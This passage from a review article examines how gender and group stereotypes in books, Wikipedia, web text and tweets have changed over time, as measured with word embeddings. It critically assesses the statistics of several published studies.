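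Each trait's score is its relative norm difference, which here is positive for traits closer to the male words. The gap is the average score of the masculine traits minus that of the feminine traits. An asterisk marks trends that remained significant after correction for testing three measures.

| Measure | Masculine traits, change per decade | Feminine traits, change per decade | Gap, change per decade |
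|---|---|---|---|
| Bem Sex-Role Inventory | 0.002 | 0.007* | −0.006* |
| Personal Attributes Questionnaire | 0.001 | 0.005* | −0.004 |
| Cejka and Eagly | 0.001 | 0.003* | −0.003 |

For the Bem inventory, the gap averaged 0.048 over the whole period. A trend of −0.006 per decade implies that it shrank from about 0.07 in the 1910s to about 0.02 in the 1990s. The other two gaps also seem to have shrunk, but the evidence is weaker. Over the longer period 1830–2010, all three declines were significant.

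Physical traits were an exception. Words such as "pretty" and "petite" stayed more closely associated with women, and "burly" and "rugged" with men. Neither list showed a significant trend. Bhatia and Bhatia had predicted this, because men's and women's bodies changed much less than their social roles.

Bhatia and Bhatia had not predicted that masculine traits would stay associated with men. According to social role theory, people infer what men and women are like from the roles they see them in, so women's entry into paid work should have weakened the link between men and traits such as "competitive". Bhatia and Bhatia suggest that women are still too rare in leadership to weaken this link, and that people still penalise women who act dominantly.

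A general drift could also produce this pattern. Suppose all adjectives moved towards the male words by 0.004 per decade. Relative to other adjectives, the Bem inventory's masculine traits would then have moved 0.002 towards women and its feminine traits 0.003 towards men. Both lists would have contributed to the decline, but the gap between them would be the same with or without the drift. The inventory's 20 neutral items, such as "reliable" and "moody", could serve as a baseline.

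Bhatia and Bhatia argue that word vectors can only test relative claims, such as whether a trait moved towards men compared with women. When they measured the feminine traits' distances from the male and female words separately, the results were inconsistent. The Bem traits moved away from the female words, though not significantly. The traits from the Personal Attributes Questionnaire moved closer to both sets of words, and those from Cejka and Eagly moved away from both. This inconsistency is another reason to doubt that separate cosines can show which old associations persisted.

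The two studies agree best on career and family. In COHA, too, the difference between men's and women's associations with these domains shrank (p = 0.006), mainly because of the career words. They agree less on science. Bhatia and Bhatia found no clear gender difference between science and the humanities and no trend, perhaps because COHA is much smaller than Google Books. However, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study of child and adult language that found four gender stereotypes with no notable difference between older and newer texts.

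### School, studying and intelligence

At least one set of gender stereotypes grew stronger. In *School, Studying, and Smarts*, Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023) trained word vectors on 200 million words of American print from 1930 to 2009, a period when women's educational attainment caught up with men's and then overtook it. They tracked six stereotypes that earlier work had linked to success in education.

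School and studying became more associated with women, and intelligence became more associated with men. The trends for studying and intelligence were almost exact mirror images. Boutyline and colleagues suspect that they are connected, and that people attributed women's success to effort while continuing to associate talent with men. The stereotypes closest to the traditional contrast between caring women and assertive men did not change.

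In *学校，勉強，知性*, a Japanese review of the study, Morikawa (2025) relates it to the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway's argument that beliefs change more slowly than society. Ridgeway holds that people interpret new arrangements through old assumptions about who is more competent, so a ranking of men above women can outlast the conditions that produced it.

The association with school has a simpler explanation, since more of the students were women. The result for intelligence is harder to explain that way, but unintelligence also became more associated with men. If writers had only come to see men as cleverer, words for stupidity should have moved towards women. Writers may instead have mentioned mental ability, whether high or low, more often when describing men. The mirror image is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two steady trends in opposite directions look like mirror images.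 Matching short-term rises and falls would be more convincing.

The result also conflicts with Garg and colleagues' finding that words for intelligence became more associated with women between the 1960s and the 1990s. The distinction between strength, content and valence can't explain the conflict, because both studies measured strength in American print. The studies covered different periods and used different word lists.

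Opinion polls agree more closely with the findings of Garg and colleagues on this point. Northwestern University reports that in 16 national polls of more than 30,000 American adults between 1946 and 2018, people stopped regarding women as less competent than men on average. Poll respondents compare the sexes directly, whereas a vector reflects whom writers mention in similar contexts. Bhatia and Bhatia note that the same polls found no change in how assertive people consider women, which fits the stability of the masculine traits in COHA. But the polls found that people came to see women as more caring, while the feminine traits in COHA became less associated with women.

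### Fourteen groups over two centuries

Research on other groups has focused on the content and valence of stereotypes. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, used the same Google Books vectors as Jones and colleagues. They ranked several hundred traits by how much closer each lay to one group than to a comparison group, rather than choosing a stereotype in advance. They did this for men and women, old and young, fat and thin, rich and poor, and for White people and five ethnic groups. For each decade, they then averaged modern valence ratings of each group's top ten traits.

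The content of stereotypes seemed to change quickly. On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later. But some associations lasted. For example, "helpless" was the top trait for poor people in every decade.

Much of this turnover is probably noise. The researchers also correlated each group's scores for all the available traits between pairs of decades. Averaged over the 14 groups, the correlations with the first decade of the 1800s were:

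| Compared with | 1810s | 1850s | 1900s | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Two identical sets of scores would have a correlation of 1. If real change had lowered it to 0.82 in one decade, the next four decades should have lowered it well below 0.76. Slow change combined with a roughly constant amount of noise in each decade fits the figures better. Small errors can also change a top ten list, because many traits have similar scores.

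Oddly, seven of the top ten traits for Asian people in the 1990s were also in the top ten for Native Americans: "egotistical", "gullible", "suave", "inconsiderate", "fussy", "listless" and "glum". Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji suggest that writers may have disparaged different non-White groups in similar terms. The overlap could also be a result of word rarity. Van Loon and colleagues found that embeddings tend to place rare words near each other. Several of these adjectives are rare, and the labels for minorities may be too.

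Valence showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. The top traits became more negative for fat, young, Asian and Native American people, and less negative for poor people. The declines were 0.06 to 0.11 points per decade, or roughly one to two points over the whole period, which is considerable on a scale from −4 to +4. Early books called fat people "jolly" and "merry", while later traits included "negligent" and "patient", though "patient" probably comes from medical writing.

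Stereotypes that showed no significant trend may still have changed. The smallest trend that reached significance was 0.05 points per decade, or about one point in two centuries, so a shift half that size could have gone undetected. Relying on modern ratings may also obscure some change, because readers in 1800 might have rated the same words differently. The researchers cite earlier surveys in which ratings of traits stayed similar over several decades, but those surveys do not reach back to 1800.

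Descriptions of ethnic groups changed more than descriptions of groups defined by gender, age, weight or class. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji link this to a theory that ethnic categories are more arbitrary than categories such as age and sex, which matter in every society. Word frequency could also contribute, because words such as "he" and "she" are extremely common, which makes their vectors less noisy and should make their associations look steadier.

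### Seventy-two groups in several corpora

Charlesworth, Sanjeev and colleagues (2023) tested the same contrast between changing words and stable valence in a larger study, *Identifying and Predicting Stereotype Change in Large Language Corpora*. It covered 36 stigmatised groups, such as immigrants and disabled people, and 36 contrasting groups, such as citizens and non-disabled people. They measured trends between 1900 and 2015 in Google Books, COHA and the New York Times, and used undated text from Common Crawl as a further comparison. They call a stereotype's top traits its "manifest" content, and the average valence, warmth and competence of those traits its "latent" content.

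The manifest content of stereotypes reportedly changed by a moderate to large amount, while latent content was more stable. *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023), an article from Northwestern's Kellogg School, gives Tessa Charlesworth's example of a stereotype of Black Americans that moved from "lazy" in the 1900s to "helpless" in the 1990s. The example illustrates this pattern, but the lists in two related studies don't show that sequence. They include "helpless" as a top trait for Black people in 1800, 1850 and 1900, but not in the 1990s or 2000.

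The measure of manifest change is also hard to interpret. According to the study's supplement, *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, the researchers compared each of a group's top ten traits in one decade with each of its top ten in the next. They averaged the cosines and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose that a group keeps exactly the same ten traits and that different traits have an average cosine of 0.25. Of the 100 pairs, ten match a trait with itself and score 1, and the other 90 score 0.25. The change score is then

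1 − (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.675

A stable stereotype would therefore appear to have changed a lot. The published scores range from 0.59 to 0.83, so they may partly reflect how varied a group's traits are within a decade. The researchers got similar results by counting how many traits dropped out of the top ten, but noise inflates that count too.

The supplement measures the trend in valence with a rank correlation between valence and time. A value of 1 means that a group's traits became more positive at every step, and −1 means that they became more negative at every step. The average was 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero, but the results differed by source. Traits became slightly more negative in Google Books (−0.17) and more positive in COHA, the balanced corpus (0.17), and both trends were significant.

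The average also conceals large changes for individual groups. In the comparison of Muslims and Christians, the correlation was 0.48 for Muslims and −0.31 for Christians. In the comparison of attractive and unattractive people, it was −0.52 for attractive people and 0.40 for unattractive people. The two groups in a pair usually moved in opposite directions, so their trends partly cancelled out in the average. The average absolute correlation was about 0.39. Even this figure doesn't distinguish a large change from a small one, because a tiny but steady decline has a correlation of −1.

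Groups that writers mentioned more often had higher manifest change scores in all three dated sources. Charlesworth suggests that public discussion gives people more opportunities to challenge a stereotype. Alternatively, a group that appears in more kinds of text may simply have more varied traits, which would raise its score without any change over time. The study's other main predictor of change was the type of group. Ethnic, religious and similar groups changed more than groups defined by their bodies, but when each source was analyzed separately, the difference was significant only in the New York Times, where the articles studied began in 1990.

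### Does negativity move from group to group?

In *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024) asked whether society maintains a constant level of negativity. They studied 58 stigmatised groups in Google Books from 1900 to 2000, without contrasting groups, and used valence scores specific to each decade instead of modern ratings. According to the supplement to the 72-group study, such a score is a trait's average cosine with words such as "good" and "pleasant" minus its average cosine with words such as "bad" and "nasty".

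The average trend in valence was −0.0030, with a 95% credible interval from −0.0042 to −0.0017. The whole interval is below zero, so the descriptions became slightly more negative. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler still treat the trend as null because it falls within a range they consider too small to matter. That choice is debatable. If the trend is per decade, as the scale of the scores suggests, valence fell by about 0.03 over the century. For comparison, homeless people, the 18th most negative group in 1900, scored −0.10.

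The researchers propose two mechanisms to explain this stability. The first, reproducibility, is that writers keep describing a group negatively, whether with the same words or new ones. The top traits for people who cannot speak included "silent", "listless" and "dull" in both 1900 and 2000. The top traits for Black people changed from words such as "coarse" and "reckless" to "sloppy" and "belligerent", but their valence, warmth and competence stayed about the same. The second mechanism, replacement, is that negativity moves from one group to another. Their historical example is the migration of Black Americans to northern cities after 1915, when hostility towards them grew as hostility towards European immigrants faded.

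Thirty-three groups counted as reproducible because their valence showed no clear trend. This classification describes the pattern but not its cause, since a group would also qualify if its scores were too noisy to reveal a change.

The researchers classified the other 25 groups, which had clear trends, as cases of replacement, in which some groups become less negative while others become more negative. But all 25 became more negative, and none of the 58 groups clearly became less so. Groups outside the sample could have become less negative, but the study did not test that. For five of the 25, the researchers themselves say that similar groups changed in the same direction, which would shift the average instead of keeping it stable.

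Some of the trends are also artefacts of changes in word meaning. The steepest is for people with HIV, whose top traits in 1900 supposedly included "spiritual", "artistic" and "helpful". Doctors did not identify the virus until the 1980s, so the labels for this group must have meant something else in 1900. "Aids", for instance, then referred only to kinds of help. "Gay" had "jolly" among its top traits in 1900 for a similar reason. The researchers found the same overall stability when they controlled for changes in the labels' meanings, but they had the data to do this for only some groups.

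A further problem is that some traits recur across many groups. By 2000, "spiteful" was a top trait for 25 of the 58 groups, up from seven in 1900. "Suave" was a top trait for 16, including blind people, homeless people and people who cannot speak, although no familiar stereotype calls these groups suave. Gang members and polygamists shared eight of their top ten traits. Rare adjectives may again have clustered around rare labels. The study controlled for the frequency of the labels but not of the traits. If such words appear in many groups' lists, the average valence will reflect the vocabulary more than writers' views of each group.

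### Can strength fall while valence stays the same?

| Study | Text | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Google Books, 1800–2000 | Strength | Weaker in four domains |
| Bhatia and Bhatia | COHA, 1910s–1990s | Strength | Weaker, mainly for feminine traits |
| Boutyline and colleagues | US print, 1930–2009 | Strength | Some stronger, others unchanged |
| Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji | Google Books, 1800–1999 | Content and valence | New words, mostly stable valence |
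| Charlesworth, Sanjeev and colleagues | Three dated sources, 1900–2015 | Content and valence | New words, more stable valence |
| Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler | Google Books, 1900–2000 | Content and valence | Stable or slightly more negative |

A list of the ten traits most strongly associated with a group always has ten entries, however weak the associations become. If writers came to describe rich and poor people almost identically, some traits would still rank highest for the poor, and those traits could be as negative as before.

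Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji found evidence that something like this happened. They correlated the trait scores of contrasting groups within each decade. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same pattern of associations.

| Groups | 1800s | 1850s | 1900s | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| White and Asian people | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
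| White and Black people | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Rich and poor people | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The rising correlation for men and women fits the weaker associations that Jones and colleagues found in the same books. The figures for Black and White people diverged until about 1900 and then converged. Less noise in the later vectors would also raise the correlations, and the convergence was less consistent in COHA. Still, the valence of the top traits can remain stable while groups grow more alike overall.

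The choice of comparison explains other conflicting findings. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, who scored immigrants on their own in Google Books, found that descriptions of them became more negative. The 72-group study, which scored immigrants against citizens and averaged three sources, found that descriptions became more positive (a rank correlation of 0.39). A group's score can improve relative to its counterpart's even as descriptions of both become more negative.

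Surveys show a similar split between content and valence, though their findings on valence differ. In the 1933 survey of Princeton students, 84% chose "superstitious" as typical of Black Americans and 75% chose "lazy". In a repeat between 2000 and 2007, the figures were 3% and 11%. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji point out that later students were reluctant to report any stereotypes, whereas text may reveal associations that people would not admit to in a survey. But *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes* (2025), which asked participants both which stereotypes they knew and which they believed, found that the traits had changed while stereotypes of Black people were, if anything, more negative than in earlier research.

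## Trends in Wikipedia and stereotypes in web text

Most historical studies use word vectors trained on books, and these vectors stop around 2000. Wikipedia began in 2001, and its dated copies let researchers track how one large body of text has changed since then. Most other web text has no reliable date, so researchers can use it to detect a stereotype but can't easily tell whether that stereotype is fading.

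### Who appears in Wikipedia

In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015) checked how many of the women and men on three lists of notable people had articles in six language editions. In most editions, women were slightly more likely than men to have an article, though the differences were not significant. Women's articles also tended to be longer. On the largest list, the median length was 458 words for women and 412 for men.

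These lists can't show that Wikipedia covers women fairly in general. One contains only people who already have articles in more than 25 language editions, and another draws partly on Wikipedia. The third comes from a book about eminent artists and scientists before 1950. Only 88 of its 4,002 names belong to women, so an encyclopedia could cover everyone on such a list and still contain very few women.

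Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015), in *First Women, Second Sex*, counted Wikipedia biographies by gender, which they inferred from the pronouns in each article. Of 893,380 biographies in the English edition in 2014, 15.5% were about women. The share was 25% for artists and 9% for scientists, athletes and politicians.

Both studies found that editors write about women and men differently. Wagner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the words in their Wikipedia article. Of the 150 words that most strongly indicated a woman, between 23% and 32% concerned family, relationships or gender, depending on the language. At most 4% of the words for men did, and the strongest indicators of a man in English came from sport and war.

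In the English Wikipedia, "divorced" occurred at 4.4 times the rate in articles about women as in articles about men. Wagner and colleagues take this to mean that an article with the word is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man. But men's articles outnumbered women's by 7.6 to 1 on their largest list, so most articles with "divorced" would still be about men.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues found the same emphasis on marriage in the summary boxes beside articles, where 6.9% of women's biographies and 1.6% of men's named a spouse. "Her husband" appeared in 4.1% of the opening summaries about women, and "first woman" in 1.9%. They also compared 20 categories of words in the opening summaries and found significant differences in only two. Words about sex were more frequent for women, and words about thinking for men.

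The links between articles are uneven too. In women's biographies, 38% of links went to other women, while in men's biographies 10% of links went to women. Graells-Garrido and colleagues report the low figure for men as not statistically significant, but their test value is what a sample of 100 links would give. The network has about four million links, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

They also ranked the biographies by PageRank, which gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Women were under-represented at the top, and their share reached 15% only when the ranking included every biography. In networks with randomly rewired links, their share settled near the expected level within the top 10,000. Part of this gap surely exists because most monarchs, generals and ministers in history were men. But search engines use links to rank pages, so the gap can make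 women harder to find.

### Did women need to be more prominent?

If Wikipedia editors hold women to a higher standard of notability than men, the women who have articles should be more prominent on average than the men. To test this, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016), in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, counted how many language editions had an article about each person, allowing for profession and decade of birth. For about 5,000 people born in the twentieth century, they also measured how widely and how often people searched for them on Google.

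Women with Wikipedia articles were slightly more prominent than the men on average. The gender gap was wider among people with articles in only a few languages than among people famous worldwide. The researchers infer a subtle "glass ceiling", in which editors agree about including very famous people but show bias when judging borderline cases.

But a higher average for women doesn't prove that editors hold them to a higher bar. Suppose editors admit everyone who scores at least 50 on some scale of prominence. If the eligible men mostly score between 50 and 60 and the eligible women are spread between 50 and 90, the women will have a higher average under the same rule. The higher bar may also be in the published sources that Wikipedia requires, since the researchers acknowledge that journalists and historians may have written only about exceptional women.

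Studies of academics allow a fairer comparison of men and women, because university staff lists don't depend on Wikipedia. According to PsyPost, earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics found that men were about twice as likely as women to have a biography, and that women often needed many more publications to get one. In the best-known case, editors repeatedly rejected drafts of physicist Donna Strickland's biography before she won a Nobel Prize (*Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap*, 2026). Fortune (2021) reported research by Francesca Tripodi showing that editors were also more likely to nominate women's pages for deletion than men's.

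ThePrint's *Wikipedia’s gender gap is reversing—at least in biology* describes a study of faculty at 146 leading US research universities, which found that female biology professors are now more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography.

### The share of biographies about women

WikiProject Women in Red is a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia's missing biographies of women. They started in July 2015, after learning that only 15.53% of the biographies in the English edition were about women.

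| Date | Women's share of English biographies |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | 15.53% |
| July 2021 | about 19% |
| December 2024 | 20.00% |
| March 2026 | 20.32% |
| June 2026 | 20.38% |

Women's share of Wikipedia biographies has risen by almost five percentage points in under twelve years. It changes slowly because new biographies are few compared with existing ones. In March 2026, WikiProject Women in Red counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies. By 20 June the total was 2,135,812, and the project's updated share implies about 435,300 women. Women therefore accounted for about 29% of the net increase. If that rate continued, the overall share would keep rising but could not exceed that figure.

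A news report from October 2026 still gives 19%, citing the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. This figure may be older or cover all languages. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, notes that almost every other edition seems at least as lopsided as the English one.

### Word vectors from 2006 to 2020

Schmahl, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?*, asked whether the associations in Wikipedia's text had also changed. They obtained complete copies of the English edition for 2006, 2008 to 2010 and 2014 to 2020, the only years available, and trained separate word2vec vectors on each copy. They also trained vectors on new articles alone, which they identified by ID numbers that had not existed two years earlier.

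The researchers scored four categories of words from the Implicit Association Test: career, family, science and the arts. Each score is the usual difference in average cosine similarity, here calculated with ten male and ten female words, and a positive score means the category is closer to the male words. They fitted a line through each category's scores and compared its slope with zero. Following Jones and colleagues, they also compared it with the slopes for 1,000 sets of random words scored against the same male and female words.

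| Category | Score in 2008 | Score in 2020 | Change per year | p, against zero | p, against random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.0004 | 0.207 | 0.633 |
| Family | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.255 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.0011 | 0.007 | 0.115 |
| Arts | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.0016 | 0.001 | 0.024 |

Three of the four trends differ significantly from zero. Family words became less female, science words went from slightly male to slightly female, and arts words became more female. Only the arts trend remains significant when compared with the trends for random words. The slopes for random words averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0006, so a set of unrelated words would often drift as far as the family words did.

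The two tests disagree partly because the copies overlap. Most of the text in the 2020 copy was also in the 2019 copy. If a few thousand articles happen to pull a word towards "she", they also do so in every later copy, so one chance shift can look like a steady trend. The test against zero treats each year as independent evidence. The random words come from the same overlapping copies, so their slopes include this effect.

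Even the comparison with random words may be too lenient. Eight unrelated words drift in different directions, and averaging cancels much of the movement. "Poetry", "novel" and "drama" appear in similar articles and probably drift together, so their average can move further by chance. A fairer comparison would use other sets of related words, such as terms for food or weather.

The arts result also depends on how many times the program reads the text during training. The researchers normally used five passes. Before correction for testing four categories, the p-value for the arts was 0.054 with one pass, 0.009 with five and 0.045 with ten. After correction, only the five-pass result would stay below 0.05. The direction was the same each time, so a shift towards women is likely, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the main table.

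### Newly added articles

In the new articles, all four slopes differed significantly from zero. Career and family words moved towards neutral, while science and arts words moved further towards women. In the comparison with random words, the p-values were 0.024 for both career and family, below 0.008 for science and 0.052 for the arts. Schmahl and colleagues write that all four categories passed this test, but the arts, the only category that stood out across the whole encyclopedia, narrowly missed the study's threshold of 0.05.

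New articles show better how people write now, because a full copy of Wikipedia retains text from as early as 2001, but they give noisier results. The new-article vectors cover only seven years, and the slopes of random words varied about 60% more than in the full copies. Article numbers are an imperfect guide to when someone wrote the text, and the method ignores edits to old articles.

The male lean of career words hardly changed across all articles, but it shrank significantly among new ones. Older text may have hidden a change in editors' habits when all articles were measured together.

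These findings differ from the trends in books. Arts words became more associated with women in Wikipedia, but Jones and colleagues found that they became less so in Google Books between 1800 and 2000. The difference could come from the period, the kind of text, or the deliberate effort to write about more women.

### How new biographies of women could move the scores

An association score compares how often a word appears near female words with how often other words do. Suppose "physics" appears near male words 900 times and near female words 100 times, a ratio of 9 to 1. In the encyclopedia as a whole, male words outnumber female words by 4 to 1. "Physics" is therefore 9/4 = 2.25 times as likely to appear near a given male word as near a given female word, so it has a male association.

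Editors then add biographies of female physicists, which put "physics" near female words another 200 times. The male-to-female ratio near "physics" falls to 3 to 1. If the encyclopedia is large enough for the overall ratio to stay at 4 to 1, the result is 3/4 = 0.75, and "physics" leans female even though three quarters of the gendered words near it are still male.

This could explain why, by 2020, science words leaned slightly towards women even though fewer than 15% of scientists' biographies were about women. Schmahl and colleagues propose markedness as a further reason. If editors write "female scientist" but not "male scientist", each woman's biography adds extra female words near "scientist".

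The same mechanism could also explain the trend in the arts. Women are much better represented among artists than among scientists, and their share of artists' biographies had reached almost 30% by 2020, so a general campaign to add biographies of women would add many painters, novelists and dancers. Schmahl and colleagues say the cause of the arts trend is unclear.

The skew of family words toward women weakened, if it changed at all. New biographies of women would be expected to strengthen it, because such biographies have tended to dwell on marriage and children. Editors may have become less likely to write about women in this way, or the new biographies may be too few to affect the skew.

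A score that moves towards women can reflect better coverage, more explicit labelling or a stronger stereotype. To separate these causes, researchers could remove the women's biographies added since 2014, retrain the vectors and see how much of the trend remains. They could also delete "female" and "woman" where they only modify a job title.

### "People" and "men" in Common Crawl

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) asked whether words for people in general lie closer to words for men than to words for women. Most tests of gender stereotypes instead compare particular subjects, such as science and the arts. The study used fastText vectors trained on the May 2017 release of Common Crawl, which contains about 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages.

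Three studies compared the same lists of 36 words for men and 38 for women with different sets of words about people. The first study used direct terms, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity". The second used personality traits, first from a general list and then from research on gender stereotypes. The third used verbs for what people do or what others do to them, such as "love" and "annoy".

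| Study | Words compared with the gender words | How much closer to men (cosine) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 words for people | 0.017 | 0.465 |
| 2A | 538 common traits | 0.013 | 0.286 |
| 2B | 178 traits from stereotype research | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 252 verbs | 0.011 | 0.264 |

All four differences were highly significant. The first effect is medium by the usual standards of psychology, and the others are smaller. Bailey and colleagues cite for comparison the effect of 1.24 that Caliskan and colleagues found for science and the arts, but that is a WEAT effect size, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

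English speakers sometimes use "he" and "man" for people of either sex, which alone could produce the result. The researchers found the same pattern after removing these words. It also held when they dropped any single word from the lists, and when they used GloVe vectors or vectors trained on biomedical text.

Word frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in frequency between the male and female lists. They add that noisier vectors for women's words could explain the result only if the noise consistently skewed in one direction, but Valentini and colleagues later used shuffled text to show that it can. Comparing two short lists can also miss a real difference because frequencies vary so widely within a list, as with "he" and "laddie".

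A baseline of random words would help here too, but none of the six checks the article describes includes one. Traits and verbs leaned male by 0.009 to 0.013, and words for people by 0.017. If ordinary nouns in these vectors also lean male by 0.01, more than half of the difference in the first study reflects the vocabulary in general. Random words in Wikipedia had almost no average lean, which suggests that such an offset is not inevitable, but it could differ between corpora.

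Bailey and colleagues also report that words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits than to masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits the idea that writers treat men as the default person and women as a special case. WEAT would hide this asymmetry because it subtracts one group's difference from the other's and reports only the result.

The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the main result. On the first list of traits, the words for women were closer to feminine traits than to masculine ones by 0.016, and the words for men were closer to masculine traits by 0.003, each with a standard error of 0.007. Equal and opposite stereotypes of about 0.009 would therefore fit the data almost as well. Even the words for men were somewhat closer to the verbs that writers use more often with women, but those verbs may be closer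 to all words for people.

### Why these vectors can't show a trend

A release of Common Crawl contains the pages that were online when its crawler visited them, some new and some years old. Word vectors trained on it average over all of that text, and each word gets a single vector with no date. The supplement to the 72-group study, *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, therefore uses Common Crawl only to compare sources, not to measure change.

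Suppose a stereotype's score fell steadily from 0.10 in pages written in 2007 to 0.06 in pages written in 2017. A crawl with equal amounts of text from every year would score roughly 0.08, the same as if the score had always been 0.08. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that most pages date from within a year or two of their inclusion. The 2017 vectors therefore mainly describe the mid-2010s, but they still provide only one point in time.

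Comparing ready-made GloVe and fastText vectors doesn't show how stereotypes in web text changed over time. The GloVe vectors come from pages collected before 2014 and the fastText vectors from 2017, but the two sets also differ in algorithm, cleaning and amount of text. To measure a trend, a researcher would have to train the same algorithm on equal amounts of text from successive crawls. Even then, a growing share of shopping sites or a stricter filter could change the scores. Following the same websites over time would reduce that risk.

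### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

Web text allows comparisons between languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) used pretrained fastText vectors, built from Wikipedia for 82 languages and from Common Crawl for 75. The study translated the English word lists with Google Translate and measured how strongly each language linked men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. It then matched each language with the country whose residents contribute most to that language's edition of Wikipedia.

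Stereotypes were stronger in richer countries and in more individualistic ones, where people put more weight on personal goals than on group loyalty. Across 63 countries, the combined score correlated with national income at 0.54 and with individualism at 0.67. When the analysis included both, only individualism remained significant. The career and family score was 0.042 for the United States and −0.003, or almost no stereotype, for Bangladesh.

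This seems to contradict the expectation that stereotypes fade as women gain education and paid work. Napp relates it to the "gender equality paradox", the finding that men and women in richer and more equal countries often differ more in their interests and occupations. People in such countries may see a woman's decision to stay at home or avoid mathematics as her free choice, whereas they may attribute the same behaviour to social rules where custom leaves her little choice. Alternatively, the text may reflect that men and women in rich countries choose different fields.

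The pattern could also be a measurement artifact, because poorer countries' languages often have less text online, which makes their vectors noisier and could pull the scores towards zero. But the relationship persisted among OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, and among the largest contributors to Wikipedia, so lack of text is unlikely to explain all of it.

Translation can also distort the scores, because six of the sixteen gender words are pronouns and some languages, including Bengali, don't distinguish "he" from "she". If the three male pronouns and the three female ones have the same translations, they cancel out, and only five of the eight words on each side contribute to the difference. A true score of 0.042 would then shrink to about 0.026, which is a large distortion but not large enough to produce the result for Bangladesh. Napp found that the overall relationship also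 held when she controlled for how strongly each language marks gender, for language family and for continent.

The word lists come from American psychology. They represent careers with words from an office economy, such as "executive", "corporation" and "salary", and use "NASA" for science and "Shakespeare" for the arts. In a country where most people farm or trade, a stereotype about men's and women's work might involve entirely different words. An alternative set of words gave similar results, but it was also designed for English speakers. Napp acknowledges that other stereotypes, such as beliefs that men should have authority over women, could be stronger in poorer countries.

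A language's combined score in Wikipedia correlated only moderately (0.59) with its score in Common Crawl. That is enough to show that the scores capture something about the languages, but individual rankings are unreliable. Languages also correspond only loosely to countries, and this is especially true of English, which people write in dozens of countries.

A difference between richer and poorer countries doesn't predict what happens as one country grows richer. The United States became far wealthier during the twentieth century, yet most studies of its books and newspapers found that the links between gender and career or family weakened. If wealth strengthens these stereotypes, other changes must have outweighed its effect. More probably, countries differ in ways that income and individualism only partly describe.

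### Short-term changes in tweets

Social media posts have exact dates, so researchers can track them over months. Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, collected English tweets from 2020 to 2022. They removed duplicates and posts by the most active 1% of users, many of whom were probably bots. A classifier then labelled tweets that mention a group as positive, negative or neutral. The group's score is

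100 × negative / (negative + positive)

The score stayed below 35 for men, represented mainly by common male names, and above 55 for women. Names may affect the classifier's scores, which would distort this gap more than it would distort the changes over time.

The women's score had a standard deviation of 2.03 over the period and the men's 0.84. To measure how much of this variation came from the choice of tweets, Zhou and colleagues drew five random samples from the January to March 2020 tweets, each containing a fifth of them. The samples' scores had standard deviations of only 0.16 for women and 0.19 for men. The full collection for each quarter is five times larger, so its scores should be less noisy. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the changes over time.

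Even with the control, a change in scores may not reflect a change in stereotypes, because news events, the pandemic and the mix of users all varied from quarter to quarter, and any of them could make tweets more negative. The scores for Black and White names both fell between June 2020 and June 2021, and both rose between December 2021 and September 2022. When the scores for two groups move together, the most likely explanation is a change in the general mood. A change in the gap between them would be better evidence that stereotypes changed.

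Zhou and colleagues also tested language models that had continued training on each new quarter of tweets. The tests paired a sentence expressing a stereotype with one expressing its opposite, and a score of 50 meant that the model had no overall preference. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation over the two years was 1.4 for the overall score but 5.8 for the race score. On StereoSet, the religion score rose from 51 to 63 while the overall score changed little. An average over several kinds of bias can therefore stay stable even when the individual scores move a lot in opposite directions.

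A similar series of models trained on COHA, covering 1810 to 2000, varied more than the Twitter models on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 for the overall score. On StereoSet, it varied about as much over two centuries as the Twitter models did over two years. Some of the short-term variation may therefore come from the models or the test sentences. Zhou and colleagues ran their resampling control only on the tweets, because training each model took about 15 days on eight processors.

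## How skew in training text reaches language models

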